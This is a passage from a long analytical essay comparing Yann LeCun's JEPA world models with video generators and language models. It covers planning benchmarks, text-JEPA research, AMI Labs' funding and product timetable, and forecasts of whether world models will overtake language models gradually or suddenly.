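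The improvement may matter for more than picture quality. Three existing robot controllers attempted 17 tasks inside each video model, and a language model judged the results. With two rounds of noise removal, the correlation between the judged results and success on real robots was 0.67 for the combined model and 0.21 for the ordinary one. With ten rounds, it was 0.62 for the combined model and 0.51 for the ordinary one, a difference well within the margin of error. All the correlations come from a single training run.

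### Planning with video

The evidence on planning favours LeCun more clearly. According to Wang and colleagues, V-JEPA 2-AC chose an action roughly 15 times faster than the adapted Cosmos model. That understates its advantage, because Cosmos examined only a tenth as many candidates. Per candidate, V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times faster. In the 16 seconds V-JEPA 2-AC took to test 8,000 candidates, Cosmos could have tested about 53.

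The team that built the JEPA ran this test and did not equalize computation between the models. The computation that video models need is also falling. If Cosmos needed only a fifth as many rounds of noise removal, the gap would shrink to about 30-fold, still a large difference for a robot that has to react quickly. In smaller experiments, Cui and colleagues found that predicting representations held up better than predicting the input when observations contained unpredictable detail or the planning task was difficult.

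Xing and colleagues would avoid most of this computation by not searching at every step. They prefer reinforcement learning inside the world model, as in Dreamer, where the computationally heavy simulation happens before the agent is deployed. The trained policy can then act quickly, but it may fail in situations its training didn't cover, which is where LeCun wants a planner.

In August 2026 LeCun drew a distinction between controlling a system and making videos of it. This is fair for planning, since an engineer running a boiler needs its temperature and pressure, not a film of it. But developers also have to test their robots, and most modern robot controllers take camera images as input, so a simulator that tests them has to produce images. animajumdar describes using Google's video model Veo as such a simulator, and says developers can edit the starting picture to see how a robot handles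 an unfamiliar object. A language model that accepts video can then judge whether the robot succeeded. A JEPA without a decoder can't be used for this kind of testing unless the controller learns to read its representations.

### Hybrids and what their success would mean

The two camps are already borrowing from each other. Scardecchia and Yang's model is a video generator with a JEPA-like training objective. Xing and colleagues propose a three-level system called PAN, in which a diffusion model handles sights and sounds, a token predictor handles their structure, and a language model plans over long periods. In *PAN*, Xing (2025) later presented the system as a world model that tracks its state over long simulations. Google DeepMind has demonstrated a simpler combination, in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a robot's plan step by step and Genie 4 renders each step. The demonstration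 did not measure how often such plans would work on a real robot.

Video models also have a commercial advantage. Film, games and social media companies will pay for better video whether or not it helps robots, and robotics has often benefited from technology developed for other markets. animajumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for another two or three years, but would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component within about five years, when robots take on longer tasks. That seems sensible, because video models in robotics produced good results for at most 20 to 30 seconds when he wrote, and a robot doing an hour of housework doesn't need to predict every frame.

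If Genie, Cosmos or their successors became the basis of capable robots, LeCun would have been right that AI needs world models but wrong that they must avoid reconstruction. Such world models would not necessarily replace language models. In PAN, a language model does the long-range planning, and Gemini models already supply the reasoning that helps keep Genie 4's simulations coherent.

A successful hybrid would be harder to count as evidence for either approach. If most of its ability came from predicting representations, and the decoder mainly let people and controllers see the result, LeCun could reasonably claim much of the credit. Developers could test this by training the same system without the reconstruction loss and measuring how much worse it plans.

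## Whether the method can compete on language

PAN relies on a language model to plan, and so does Google DeepMind's pairing of Gemini with Genie. A successor to language models would have to work without one, so it would need to read, reason and write at least as well as they do. JEPAs have done best on images and video, and text has proved much harder for them.

### Why hidden words are hard to predict

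Predicting the representation of a hidden part works for pictures but goes wrong with a sentence such as "She put the … on the table", where the missing word could be "keys", "soup", "contract" or any of hundreds of others. As with the ball on the ridge, the predictor averages the possibilities, and the average may not correspond to any word.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* reports tests of a JEPA trained on 3 million sentences. A classifier that used the frozen encoder's representations did no better than guessing. It was right 50% of the time when telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and 33% of the time when choosing which of three logical relations held between two sentences. BERT, an older kind of language model that gives every possible hidden word a probability, reached 82% and 60% after training on the same sentences.

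The failure occurred in one design, a JEPA with a slowly updated copy of its encoder, and another result in the same study suggests a way to avoid it. BYOL, a related method, trains an encoder to give two versions of a sentence similar representations. When each version had different words hidden, BYOL also scored 50% on the film reviews. When one version was the original and the other had a few words replaced with plausible alternatives, it scored 62%. What a text JEPA learns evidently depends heavily on which texts it is trained to match.

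### Two early compromises

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, avoided the problem by keeping the language model and adding a second aim to its training:

loss = next-token loss + λ · (JEPA loss)

The JEPA part uses pairs of texts with the same content, such as a description in English and the code that carries it out. The model learns to predict the representation of one from the other, and λ sets how much weight this prediction has in training. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on search patterns, school mathematics and database queries, with models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Its main limitation is that few texts come in such pairs. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) notes that a later method, Semantic Tube Prediction, was an attempt to remove the need for them.

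Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), an independent group, point out in *ER-JEPA* that two representations can match closely while the model's predictions remain inaccurate or unstable. Their method stores earlier training pairs and retrieves relevant ones at each step, and it beat LLM-JEPA on all four of their data sets. Both methods still produce a language model that writes one token at a time.

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) moved further from next-token prediction. The model takes a picture or video and a question, and predicts a representation of the answer. If the question is what will happen when someone flips a light switch, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right but have no words in common. A text encoder can place them close together, so the model has one target to predict. A separate decoder turns the prediction into words when they are needed.

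The full model has 1.6 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller version and an ordinary vision-language model on the same data with the same image encoder. The JEPA had about half as many trainable parameters. After 15 million samples, it scored 14.8 on captions, while the vision-language model scored 7.1. The right label was among its top five guesses 41% of the time, compared with 27% for the other model. But the JEPA's caption score had already reached 14.7 after 5 million samples and barely improved after that. The questions used to test the full model also tested perception more than knowledge and reasoning, and it answered them by choosing from a list.

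### Good views and bad views

In October 2026 Balestriero and LeCun, who both work at AMI Labs and at universities, made a more ambitious case for text JEPAs. They started from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that as image models and text models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way. They argued that size matters less than the choice of positive pairs, the inputs that a JEPA learns to represent alike.

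In a good view, the two inputs are separate observations of one scene and have only that scene in common. For example, two people might describe the same photograph as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea". In a bad view, both inputs come from a single observation, such as one caption with different words hidden, so they also share the author's wording.

Suppose an encoder has room for two numbers, and there are three features it could record. Each figure is the correlation of a feature between the two members of a pair:

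| Feature | Two maskings of one caption | Two captions of one scene |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plain or flowery style | 0.8 | 0 |
| Indoors or outdoors | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A JEPA keeps the features that agree best across pairs. With good views, it keeps the subject and the location, but with bad views it keeps the style instead of the location. No image encoder can determine a caption's style, so with bad views the number that represents style, one of only two, can never match anything in the picture.

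Balestriero and LeCun measured this effect in encoders trained on captions of photographs from Flickr. The scene accounted for 80% of the main features in the good-view encoder, 66% in the bad-view encoder, and 61% in a model trained on next-token prediction.

### The Platonic Representation Theorem

The theorem concerns an idealized world with a finite number of states. Let z be a state and gₘ(z) the way it appears in medium m, for instance as a photograph or a caption. An encoder fₘ trains on that medium alone. Under the theorem's conditions, every such encoder satisfies

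fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ · h(z)

where h is a single representation of the world and Qₘ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The encoders end up like two maps of one town, one printed with north at the top and the other with east.

In the proof, every state has exactly one photograph and one caption, so replacing the photographs with captions only renames the states. If the same states are also paired equally often in both media, the two encoders have the same training problem and reach the same solution.

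This requires every observation to identify its state completely, which a caption never does for a photograph. Training must also reach the exact minimum with unlimited data, and the best solution must be unique apart from rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness when a penalty makes the numbers in the representation uncorrelated, provided the features the encoder keeps stand out clearly from those it drops. They assume uniqueness for SIGReg, which they used in their experiments. They also bound the mismatch when two media pair up different states. The bound was loose in 300 small simulated worlds, where the mismatch never exceeded 18% of it.

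The theorem compares two representations directly. It does not cover JEPAs with a learned predictor that takes actions as input, the kind a robot would use to plan, and this is its most important limit for LeCun's wider programme. The theorem helps explain how text and vision might share a representation, but it does not show whether either could support good plans.

### Next-token prediction as a JEPA

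The paper's argument against language models begins by rewriting their loss. Let h(c) be the representation of the text so far, w_y the list of numbers that stands for the correct next token, and wᵥ the list for any token v in the vocabulary:

loss = −h(c) · w_y + log Σᵥ exp(h(c) · wᵥ)

The first term of the loss pulls the text's representation towards that of the correct token. The second pushes it away from those of the whole vocabulary, which prevents collapse. The loss therefore has the form of a JEPA whose pairs are a text and its continuation. These are bad views, because both parts come from the same document and share its author's style.

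The rewriting is exact, but Balestriero and LeCun describe as heuristic the conclusion that a language model wastes capacity on wording, because their theorem about bad views assumes a different kind of loss. They also say that wording is a nuisance only for alignment between media. A good-view JEPA learns to drop information about wording, which is essential for writing. A model that continues a story has to keep to the narrator's tone, and one that continues a program has to reuse the variable name from fifty lines earlier.

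### A small model against large ones

Balestriero and LeCun compare representations by counting shared neighbours. For example, an image encoder might place a photograph of a dog on a sofa nearest to photographs of a wolf and of a cat on a sofa, while a text encoder places its caption nearest to the captions for the cat on a sofa and a child on a sofa. The photograph and its caption share one of two neighbours, so the score is 0.5. If the next photograph and its caption share none, the average falls to 0.25. The real test uses ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, and the score expected by chance is about 0.01.

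The image encoder was DINOv2. The first three text models in the table have the same size and learned from the same texts, which describe 940 million web images:

| Text model | Parameters | Alignment with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
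| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

With good views, the JEPA had already reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, whereas next-token prediction needed 900 million to reach 0.111. Next-token prediction used 42 times as many samples but 14 times as many tokens, because each good-view sample contains three texts.

The JEPA shared 1.84 of ten neighbours with DINOv2, while Qwen, a model 660 times larger, shared 1.54. An AI influencer quoted by Cadot took this as proof that LeCun had been right, but the JEPA's much larger lead over next-token prediction on identical texts is better evidence about the method. The result against Qwen also depended on a setting that the researchers chose after looking at the benchmark. A run with twice the weight on SIGReg scored only 0.121, below Qwen's 0.154, though the average of all four runs, 0.168, was still above it.

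The source of the good views is a bigger concern. An image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the training text already contained information from the images. In a smaller experiment, good views that included these captions scored 0.107. When a language model instead paraphrased the original web text without using the images, the score fell to 0.060, barely above the 0.055 for bad views of that text.

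Better text is only part of the explanation, because the training aim also makes a difference. On the Flickr captions, Balestriero and LeCun also gave the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in each training example. Its alignment with an image JEPA rose only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the good-view JEPA reached 0.062.

### A scaling law for alignment

Balestriero and LeCun also looked for an equation that would predict the effect of more training. Here they measured how often the right caption came first when a program searched for the caption of a Flickr photograph, after a single linear map had lined up the two representations. If q is the share of training items with good views, M the number of samples and N the number of different images, their equation is

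score = a + d·log M + b·log(1 + q^α · M^β · N^γ / c)

The remaining letters are constants fitted to 45 runs. With these constants, the formula predicted the results of 85 new runs before they were trained. The typical error was 0.0093, about the same as the 0.0096 difference between two runs that differ only in their random starting point.

This careful test gives JEPAs something like the predictability that language models have long had. But the equation covers only one 33-million-parameter model and has no term for model size. It also failed at 320 million samples, where it predicted 0.455 for good views and the model scored 0.418, probably because the model had by then trained on the same images 31 times. A 335-million-parameter version collapsed in both attempts to train it on web text.

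More fundamentally, the equation predicts agreement with an image encoder, and nobody has shown that this agreement tracks skill at reasoning or code. The researchers tested one purely linguistic skill, judging how similar two sentences are. A good-view JEPA's ratings correlated with people's at 0.63, compared with 0.55 for BERT and 0.83 for an ordinary sentence encoder trained on a billion matched sentences.

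The JEPA also does not generate text, so for a demonstration, Balestriero and LeCun fine-tuned a small language model to turn its representations into image captions. On video, the captions often missed the actions and speech that people mention, which is a serious gap if the goal is to describe how a situation changes.

### Language models that read a JEPA's output

In November Balestriero and LeCun (2026) followed this up with a method they call Platonic Reasoning, which addresses the shortage of good views by using a language model to generate them. Given a sentence, the language model infers the scene behind it and writes a new description of that scene. On the Flickr captions, these generated descriptions worked better than real captions of the same photograph. The right caption ranked first for 31% of test pictures with the generated descriptions, compared with 25% with the real captions.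 This is probably because a second human caption adds details that the encoder cannot infer from the first, whereas the generated details vary, so the encoder learns to ignore them.

A 109-million-parameter JEPA trained this way on 10 million Wikipedia sentences scored 0.188 with a larger version of DINOv2. All 30 language models in the comparison scored lower, including one with 284 billion parameters. This answers the complaint about the image captioner, because none of the training text was generated from images.

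The comparison also shows that alignment is a poor measure of ability. The main language models in the October paper's comparison, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, date from 2024. The November test added much newer open models, such as Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Qwen2.5-72B still had the highest score of the language models, at 0.169. If alignment with DINOv2 measured general intelligence, two years of progress in reasoning and programming should have raised it. The comparison included no closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

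Platonic Reasoning then uses the JEPA to answer questions about data that language models seldom encounter, such as physical simulations. A frozen encoder turns a simulation into a representation. Ten examples with descriptions are enough to fit a linear map from this representation to the text JEPA's. A program finds the five stored descriptions nearest to the mapped result, and a language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads them together with the question. On open questions about simulations, the scores out of 100 were:

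| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model with five random descriptions | 36.4 |
| Best vision-language model fine-tuned on the same ten examples | 51.3 |
| Language model with descriptions found through the JEPA | 66.2 |
| The same, with an ordinary sentence encoder in place of the JEPA | 69.0 |

The method clearly extracts something useful from ten examples, but the last row shows that the advantage did not come from the JEPA. There were only 1,266 different descriptions to search, so any good sentence encoder could tell them apart. Most of the gain came from recognizing which of seven physical systems the simulation showed. The simulation encoder, Walrus, is not a JEPA either. The grading was also not fully independent, since gpt-oss-120b was one of the two judges of its own answers, although the other judge was one of the competing models.

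The text JEPA mattered more for questions about photographs, where the language is freer. A language model given its representations answered 44% of these questions correctly with ten matched examples and 47.5% with more than 80,000. A version with an ordinary sentence encoder scored below 44% even with all the examples. But Qwen3.8-27B, which takes photographs as input directly, scored 81.5%, and a text-only language model scored 43% from the questions alone.

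### Replacement or division of labour

None of this evidence supports the claim that JEPAs can replace language models. No text JEPA covered here has written a program, proved a theorem or carried out a long task, and in each system that produces text, a decoder or a language model generates it. There is strong evidence that good views align text with vision more efficiently, but language models largely don't need that skill for the office and programming work that makes them valuable.

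Better training data is a more plausible benefit, though the control with paired captions suggests that new data would help language models little unless developers also changed the training objective. LLM-JEPA changes the objective while keeping next-token prediction, and its gains on code and mathematics are a reason to try it at larger scale. If it worked at that scale, it would improve language models rather than replace them.

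The results best fit a division of labour in which a specialized encoder represents a simulation, a brain recording or a video, and a language model reasons about it and explains it. That could be very useful in science, where matched text is scarce. But the JEPA would not be the main source of the system's ability, and an ordinary sentence encoder can sometimes replace it. At present, text JEPAs depend more on language models than language models depend on them. A language model wrote the scenes from which the Wikipedia JEPA learned, and Balestriero and LeCun started training a larger version, which reached 0.195, from the weights of BERT.

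## AMI Labs, its timetable and the case for a gradual climb

LeCun's recent work on text came from AMI Labs, but the company is looking for the first applications of its technology in factories, hospitals and robotics. By December 2026 it had published a good deal of research but had not released a product.

### The company and its money

LeCun registered the company in Paris on 15 December 2025, less than a month after telling his colleagues at Meta that he would leave. He is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who until then ran Nabla, a French company whose software writes up doctors' consultations. Smith (2025) reported that LeBrun would stay on at Nabla as chairman and chief AI scientist. Saining Xie is AMI's chief science officer, Pascale Fung heads research and innovation, and Michael Rabbat runs the work on world models.

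In March 2026 AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, at the time the largest seed round (a start-up's first big sale of shares) by a European company. Its *Official launch* (2026) lists five co-leaders of the round, including Jeff Bezos's investment office. Other backers include Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. The company has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the investors valued the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money. Their investment raised that to about $4.5 billion and gave them a little under a quarter of the company.

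This is a lot of money for a small team. Sacra (2026), an investment research firm, puts the staff at roughly 10 at launch, with plans for 30 to 50. But it is very little compared with what a leading language-model company spends. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its adjusted costs for the quarter were therefore about $21 billion. That rate comes to about $84 billion a year, some 80 times what AMI raised.

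The gap matters less while JEPAs are small. Training V-JEPA 2 took about 61,000 processor-hours, which would cost less than $200,000 at $3 an hour. A run using 500 times as many hours, about what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, would cost around $90 million. AMI could afford one or two runs of that size and still pay its researchers for years, but not the dozens, many of them failures, that a company with OpenAI's budget can make.

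### What AMI has released

AMI's policy is to publish its research. In an interview summarized in TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, LeCun said, "You cannot call it research unless you publish." He argued that a laboratory that listens only to itself comes to believe its own hype, and he complained that the big laboratories were becoming more closed.

Under the policy, AMI published theory papers for most of the year. In October it released a paper and code for H-JEPA, the planner with several levels. All five authors gave AMI as their affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by AMI staff had ties to previous employers. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that H-JEPA's three levels raised the success rate in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%. The same article covers RoboJEPA, which trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on several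 kinds of robot and found that planning improved predictably with more computation. French Tech Journal treats RoboJEPA as part of AMI's programme and calls its scaling law the company's most exposed bet so far. AMI also hired Mahmoud Assran, the first author of the V-JEPA 2 paper.

Rabbat said at a conference in September that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss what it planned to sell, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Even companies that supply data to world-model developers often do not know what the data are for. As of 25 November, AMI had no product, no official model and no API (a service through which other developers can run a model), and the updates page on its website contained only the launch note from March.

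AMI's first partner, Nabla, has an exclusive agreement to build healthcare agents on AMI's models, and LeCun has named Toyota and Samsung as companies AMI would work with first. TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and its subsidiary Analog signed memoranda of understanding with AMI in October. The memoranda are not binding. Nabla is an odd first partner for a company that wants to master the physical world, since Nabla's current business is turning conversations into medical notes, which language models do well. LeBrun's position at both companies probably explains the partnership better than the technology does.

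### A timetable that moves

FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product* (2026) collects what the company has said about its schedule. In January LeBrun expected to wait about a year for "the first things we can use in the product". In March LeCun promised first models "quickly", while LeBrun cautioned that AMI was not the kind of start-up that releases a product in three months. An April report on the trade site AI News put a saleable product "maybe five years" away. In July the company planned to spend the rest of 2026 refining its model and hoped industry would be using it in 2027. On 1 October LeCun told Forlini that the first product would appear "soon" and that open models might be involved.

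Some of this is less contradictory than it sounds, because an open research model, a trial in one partner's factory and a product that anyone can buy are different things. AMI could plausibly manage the first in months and the last in years. LeBrun's estimate of January 2026 falls due in a few weeks, and the hope for 2027 can still be met. But with so many dates in circulation, AMI will almost certainly meet at least one, which makes its timetable hard to judge.

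LeCun's predictions about the whole field are easier to line up:

| Date | Prediction | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Language models are a passing fad | No date |
| January 2025 | A new paradigm will arrive in three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Before November 2025 | World-model systems may take about a decade to mature | Mid-2030s |
| April 2026 (AMI) | A saleable product is perhaps five years away | About 2031 |
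| June 2026 | Language models will be largely obsolete within five years | By mid-2031 |

The first comes from the headline of a Fortune (2023) article, published the week Meta released I-JEPA as the first step in LeCun's programme. Three and a half years later, calling language models a fad looks badly wrong, whatever happens next, because one has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun made the January 2025 prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2025) attributes the estimate of a decade to him in its report on his plans to leave Meta.

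Between January 2025 and June 2026, the latest predicted date for the change moved from the start of 2030 to the middle of 2031. It moved by the same seventeen months that had passed, so the change was as far off as before, a pattern familiar from other technology forecasts. This is not strictly a missed deadline, since a new paradigm can exist for years before it makes the old one obsolete, and the earliest date in the January 2025 prediction is still more than a year away.

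LeCun argues that world models will overtake language models gradually, but his predictions taken together suggest a sudden change. If AMI has nothing to sell until about 2031 and language models are obsolete by the middle of that year, world models would have to replace them in writing, programming and research almost as soon as they went on sale. Even if industrial use begins in 2027, that leaves only four years for a method that LeCun has said may need ten to mature. Either his ten-year estimate is too long or his prediction that language models will be "largely obsolete" is too strong, and the second seems much more likely.

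In July his own chief executive, LeBrun, made the weaker claim that world models and language models are "complementary, not replaceable", which implies that each would do different work.

### What FutureSearch expects

The forecasting company FutureSearch has put numbers on AMI's prospects. In FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, written after LeCun became a partner at the investment firm 224 Ventures in August 2026, the median date for AMI's first public product, model or API is March 2028. The later update kept that median and spelled out the rest:

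| Date | Chance that AMI has released something by then |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | 10% |
| 1 October 2027 | 25% |
| 1 March 2028 | 50% |
| 1 February 2029 | 75% |
| 1 June 2030 | 90% |

The forecaster uses informed judgement, which means defining an event precisely enough to tell later whether it happened, listing the dated facts, weighing reasons for an early or late result, and then adjusting the estimate to be consistent with the answers to related questions. LeCun's laboratory at Meta regularly published trained models along with its papers, which is a reason to expect an early release from AMI. But AMI works through private partners, which is a reason to expect a later one, because a hospital system that only Nabla's customers can use would not count as public.

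The benchmark forecast gave AMI a 21% chance of beating leading language models before 2028 on a recognized benchmark or in an independently verified test. By mid-November FutureSearch's *Before January 1, 2028, will AMI Labs publicly demonstrate a world-model-based system* (2026) had lowered this to 15%. Part of the drop is due to the shorter time remaining. If the first figure dates from mid-August, three of about sixteen months had passed, which alone would lower 21% to about 17.5%, assuming a constant monthly chance of success.

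The system must officially be AMI's, its rivals must be the leading language models of the day, and the test must be one that others recognize. The October comparison in which a small text JEPA beat Qwen2.5-72B meets none of these conditions. FutureSearch regards it as academic work that used its own measure against an open model well behind the leaders. The leaders are also improving at physical tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has reached 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about what a robot sees, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in the robot simulation RoboDojo Sim.

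Under these conditions the question can be settled fairly, but it is a poor measure of LeCun's idea. Meta's JEP-AV scored 0.2 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on IntPhys-X in November. Even a twenty-point lead would not have counted, because the model came from Meta, not AMI. AMI could also win on one narrow test of intuitive physics without getting any closer to replacing language models at anything people pay for.

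For the question of succession, a separate and much longer forecast is more relevant. FutureSearch also estimated when AMI will match the generality of the leading companies' models, and arrived at a median of June 2038. The number combines three stories:

- With a probability of 60%, the present leaders stay dominant and AMI needs more than a decade to catch up.
- With a probability of 25%, a rapid breakthrough brings AMI level between mid-2029 and the end of 2032.
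- With a probability of 15%, AMI turns to specialized products for good or its method fails to generalize.

LeCun's prediction that language models will be obsolete by mid-2031 would require something like an early version of the second story. "Rapid" here refers only to how soon AMI catches up. World models could slowly and visibly close the gap over the years before that, or they could pass language models within months.

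All these figures need a wide margin of error. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, and AMI came last on every measure in FutureSearch's comparison of similar start-ups, which the author thinks may be mainly a result of that belief. The forecasts come with no track record on questions of this kind and no calculation that would let someone else reproduce the 60, 25 and 15. Because FutureSearch adjusts its answers to agree with one another, three forecasts that point the same way are closer to one opinion than to three. A small difference in wording can also move a date by a year. FutureSearch does not count H-JEPA, whose code is already public, because it is a research release, but a looser reading of "model" would have settled the first question in October.

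The valuation forecast is a useful check because investors have money at stake. FutureSearch expects AMI to be worth $5.5 billion at the end of 2027, about a fifth more than its $4.5 billion value in March 2026, and gives nearly even odds that AMI will not have raised new money by then. Safe Superintelligence, another start-up without a product, went from $5 billion to $32 billion in less than a year. A forecaster who expected world models to overtake language models suddenly and soon would probably expect a much larger rise in AMI's value.

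### Animals first

LeCun was predicting gradual progress before AMI existed. In his March 2024 interview with Fridman, he said that human-level AI would arrive in stages rather than through a single discovery that suddenly made a machine as clever as a person. He said that systems would first learn from video how the world works, then acquire memory, then learn to plan, and that getting all this to work together would take at least a decade. He expects machines to reach the level of a cat before they reach that of a person. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still saying that no machine can do what a house cat can.

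If he is right about the order, progress would be hard to miss well before world models could replace language models. A robot with a cat's grasp of the world could cross a cluttered room, jump onto a shelf it had never seen and learn to open a cupboard by watching. It still could not do a language model's work, because it could not read.

That order comes from biology, though, and machines have not followed it so far. They passed the bar exam before they could clear a table. Evolution got from cat-level to human-level intelligence without books, whereas a company with a cat-level world model could immediately train it on human writing. The time needed to reach human level would then depend on how well the method learns from text. On present evidence it does so rather badly, and this weakness in LeCun's own approach supports his view that progress will be gradual.

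LeCun's own career includes examples of both slow and fast change. In his *Daedalus* dialogue with Manyika, he recalls being struck by how quickly neural networks revived some fifteen years earlier. Speech recognition engineers adopted deep learning within eighteen months of the first papers showing that it worked. Yet LeCun had built his convolutional networks, which now run in phone cameras and medical scanners, in the late 1980s, and the method took two decades to become good enough for wide use. Speech recognition was an easy case, because engineers could swap one component for a better one and measure the result on tests they already had. A language model that millions of people use for many purposes is much harder to replace. Still, anyone who had extrapolated from the first twenty years would not have expected such rapid adoption.

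### Parts that nobody has built

The agent LeCun designed still lacks a general configurator, a lasting memory and a way to learn for months without forgetting. Such inventions rarely arrive together, and if each takes two or three years and some depend on others, completing the agent would take about a decade. Progress would appear as a series of papers, each making one new thing possible.

This is a good argument about how long the work will take, but a weaker one about how the end of it will look. Suppose that an agent needs all six of its modules to work on a given task and that their failures are independent:

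| Reliability of each module | Reliability of the whole agent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

The modules could improve steadily while the agent remained nearly useless, and then the agent would improve very quickly. Researchers who measured each module would anticipate this, but customers, journalists and most governments might not, because they would judge by the finished robot.

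The missing parts may also come from AI rather than from people. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 mathematical problems in a single release, and some of what LeCun needs, such as a penalty that prevents collapse without distorting the representation, is partly a mathematical problem. Language models could greatly shorten that work. They can help less with a robot's memory that has to last for months in a real house, because testing it means running the robot for months.

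### The price of physical data

Robots gather experience in real time, whereas the developers of language models could download their training text. One robot working ten hours a day needs 1,600 days, more than four years, to collect the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. This limit on data collection is the most concrete reason to expect a slow climb, and entrepreneurs already face it. The Associated Press reports that robots can't learn much from models trained on books. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026), a trade report, gives a chapter to China's advantage in physical data. AMI was advertising for a robot operator in early November.

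But the delay depends mostly on the number of robots. A thousand of them would collect the same 16,000 hours in under two days. If a robot and its operator cost $50 an hour, a million hours would cost $50 million, about 5% of AMI's seed round. Buying and staffing a thousand robots might take a year or two, but the data would then arrive quickly. Variety is harder to buy than hours, since a thousand arms sorting parcels in one warehouse would produce mostly similar recordings.

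This argument is also hard for LeCun to make, because his method is supposed to avoid the problem. V-JEPA 2 learned from internet video and needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to control an arm. If that approach extends to harder tasks, a shortage of physical data will not slow world models for long. If every new skill instead takes thousands of hours of demonstrations, progress will be slow, and robots built on JEPAs will have lost much of their advantage over those built on language models.

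### Open papers and factory customers

A company that publishes its methods can't easily keep a lead. When AMI posts a paper with code, Google, Meta and a growing number of start-ups can try it within days. One founder, Louis Castricato, gave up his studies of language models at Brown in his eighth year to start a world-model company called Overworld, according to the Associated Press. With many teams making small improvements to the same published design, progress should be spread out and visible, and no single laboratory should be able to pull ahead unnoticed.

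Copying could also make progress more sudden. If AMI published a recipe that clearly improved with computation, a rival with 80 times its budget could train a far larger version at once. The public record would then go from a modest research model to a very strong commercial one with nothing in between. The rival would not have to publish its own work, either. AMI publishes papers, but both it and its competitors keep their product plans secret, and ClawBeat describes the silence as a deliberate way to avoid attracting rivals. Outsiders can therefore follow the ideas quite well but learn very little about the largest models.

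The last reason for expecting a gradual climb is commercial. LeCun says that the near-term uses are industrial, such as controlling factories, engines and other complex systems, and he gives this as one reason for leaving Meta, whose business is connecting people. Sacra expects AMI to go on training its models on video before it tests applications with partners. Industrial customers are also slow to adopt new systems, because a plant operator has to connect the model to its own sensors, run it beside the existing controls and satisfy inspectors before letting it control a valve. Success with jet engines would do little to speed up the next sale, to a hospital.

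LeCun, however, told Gamble that AMI is making "generic foundation models" for any situation in which an intelligent system has to run something physical, rather than one model for engines and another for hospitals. Each narrow use is a way to sell such a model and is little evidence of how much it can do. ChatGPT's makers also began with a general model and found the uses later.

Industrial use may hide progress as well. Sacra notes that customers in regulated industries may need a model that runs on their own premises, sometimes on computers cut off from the internet. Users post a chatbot's new abilities on social media within an hour of its release, but if a world model halved the fuel a steelworks wastes, the owner and AMI would have little reason to tell anyone else how it was done.

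## The case for a sudden overtaking

World models could improve smoothly for years and still overtake language models suddenly. People judge a method by its best current system, and the size of that system can jump even when the method improves steadily.

### How two smooth curves can produce a jump

An invented example shows how this could happen. Let C be the amount of computation used in training, in arbitrary units, and suppose that the two methods have these errors:

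old method: C^(−0.05)

new method: 3 · C^(−0.10)

The factor of 3 gives the new method a worse start, and the larger exponent makes its error fall faster. The errors are equal when C^0.05 = 3, so the crossover comes at C = 3²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁹. Suppose developers start at 10⁶ and use four times as much computation each year:

| Year | Computation | Old method's error | New method's error |
|---|---|---|---|
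| 0 | 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 × 10⁷ | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The new method takes almost six years to match the old one. The new method's error takes about three years to go from 10% above the old method's to 10% below it, which is too slow to count as a sudden overtaking.

Now suppose data centres built for the old method already supply 10¹² units, while researchers have tried the new method only at 10⁶. If a company switches its data centres to the new method, the ten-year climb takes one training run. The new method's best result falls from 0.75 to 0.19, which moves it from far behind the old method's 0.25 to clearly ahead.

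Small experiments would give some warning. Between 10⁶ and 10⁸, the new method's error falls from 1.5 times the old method's to 1.2 times. A researcher who plotted this could predict the crossover, but only by extending the line well past the data, and few companies would commit a data centre to the new method on that basis.

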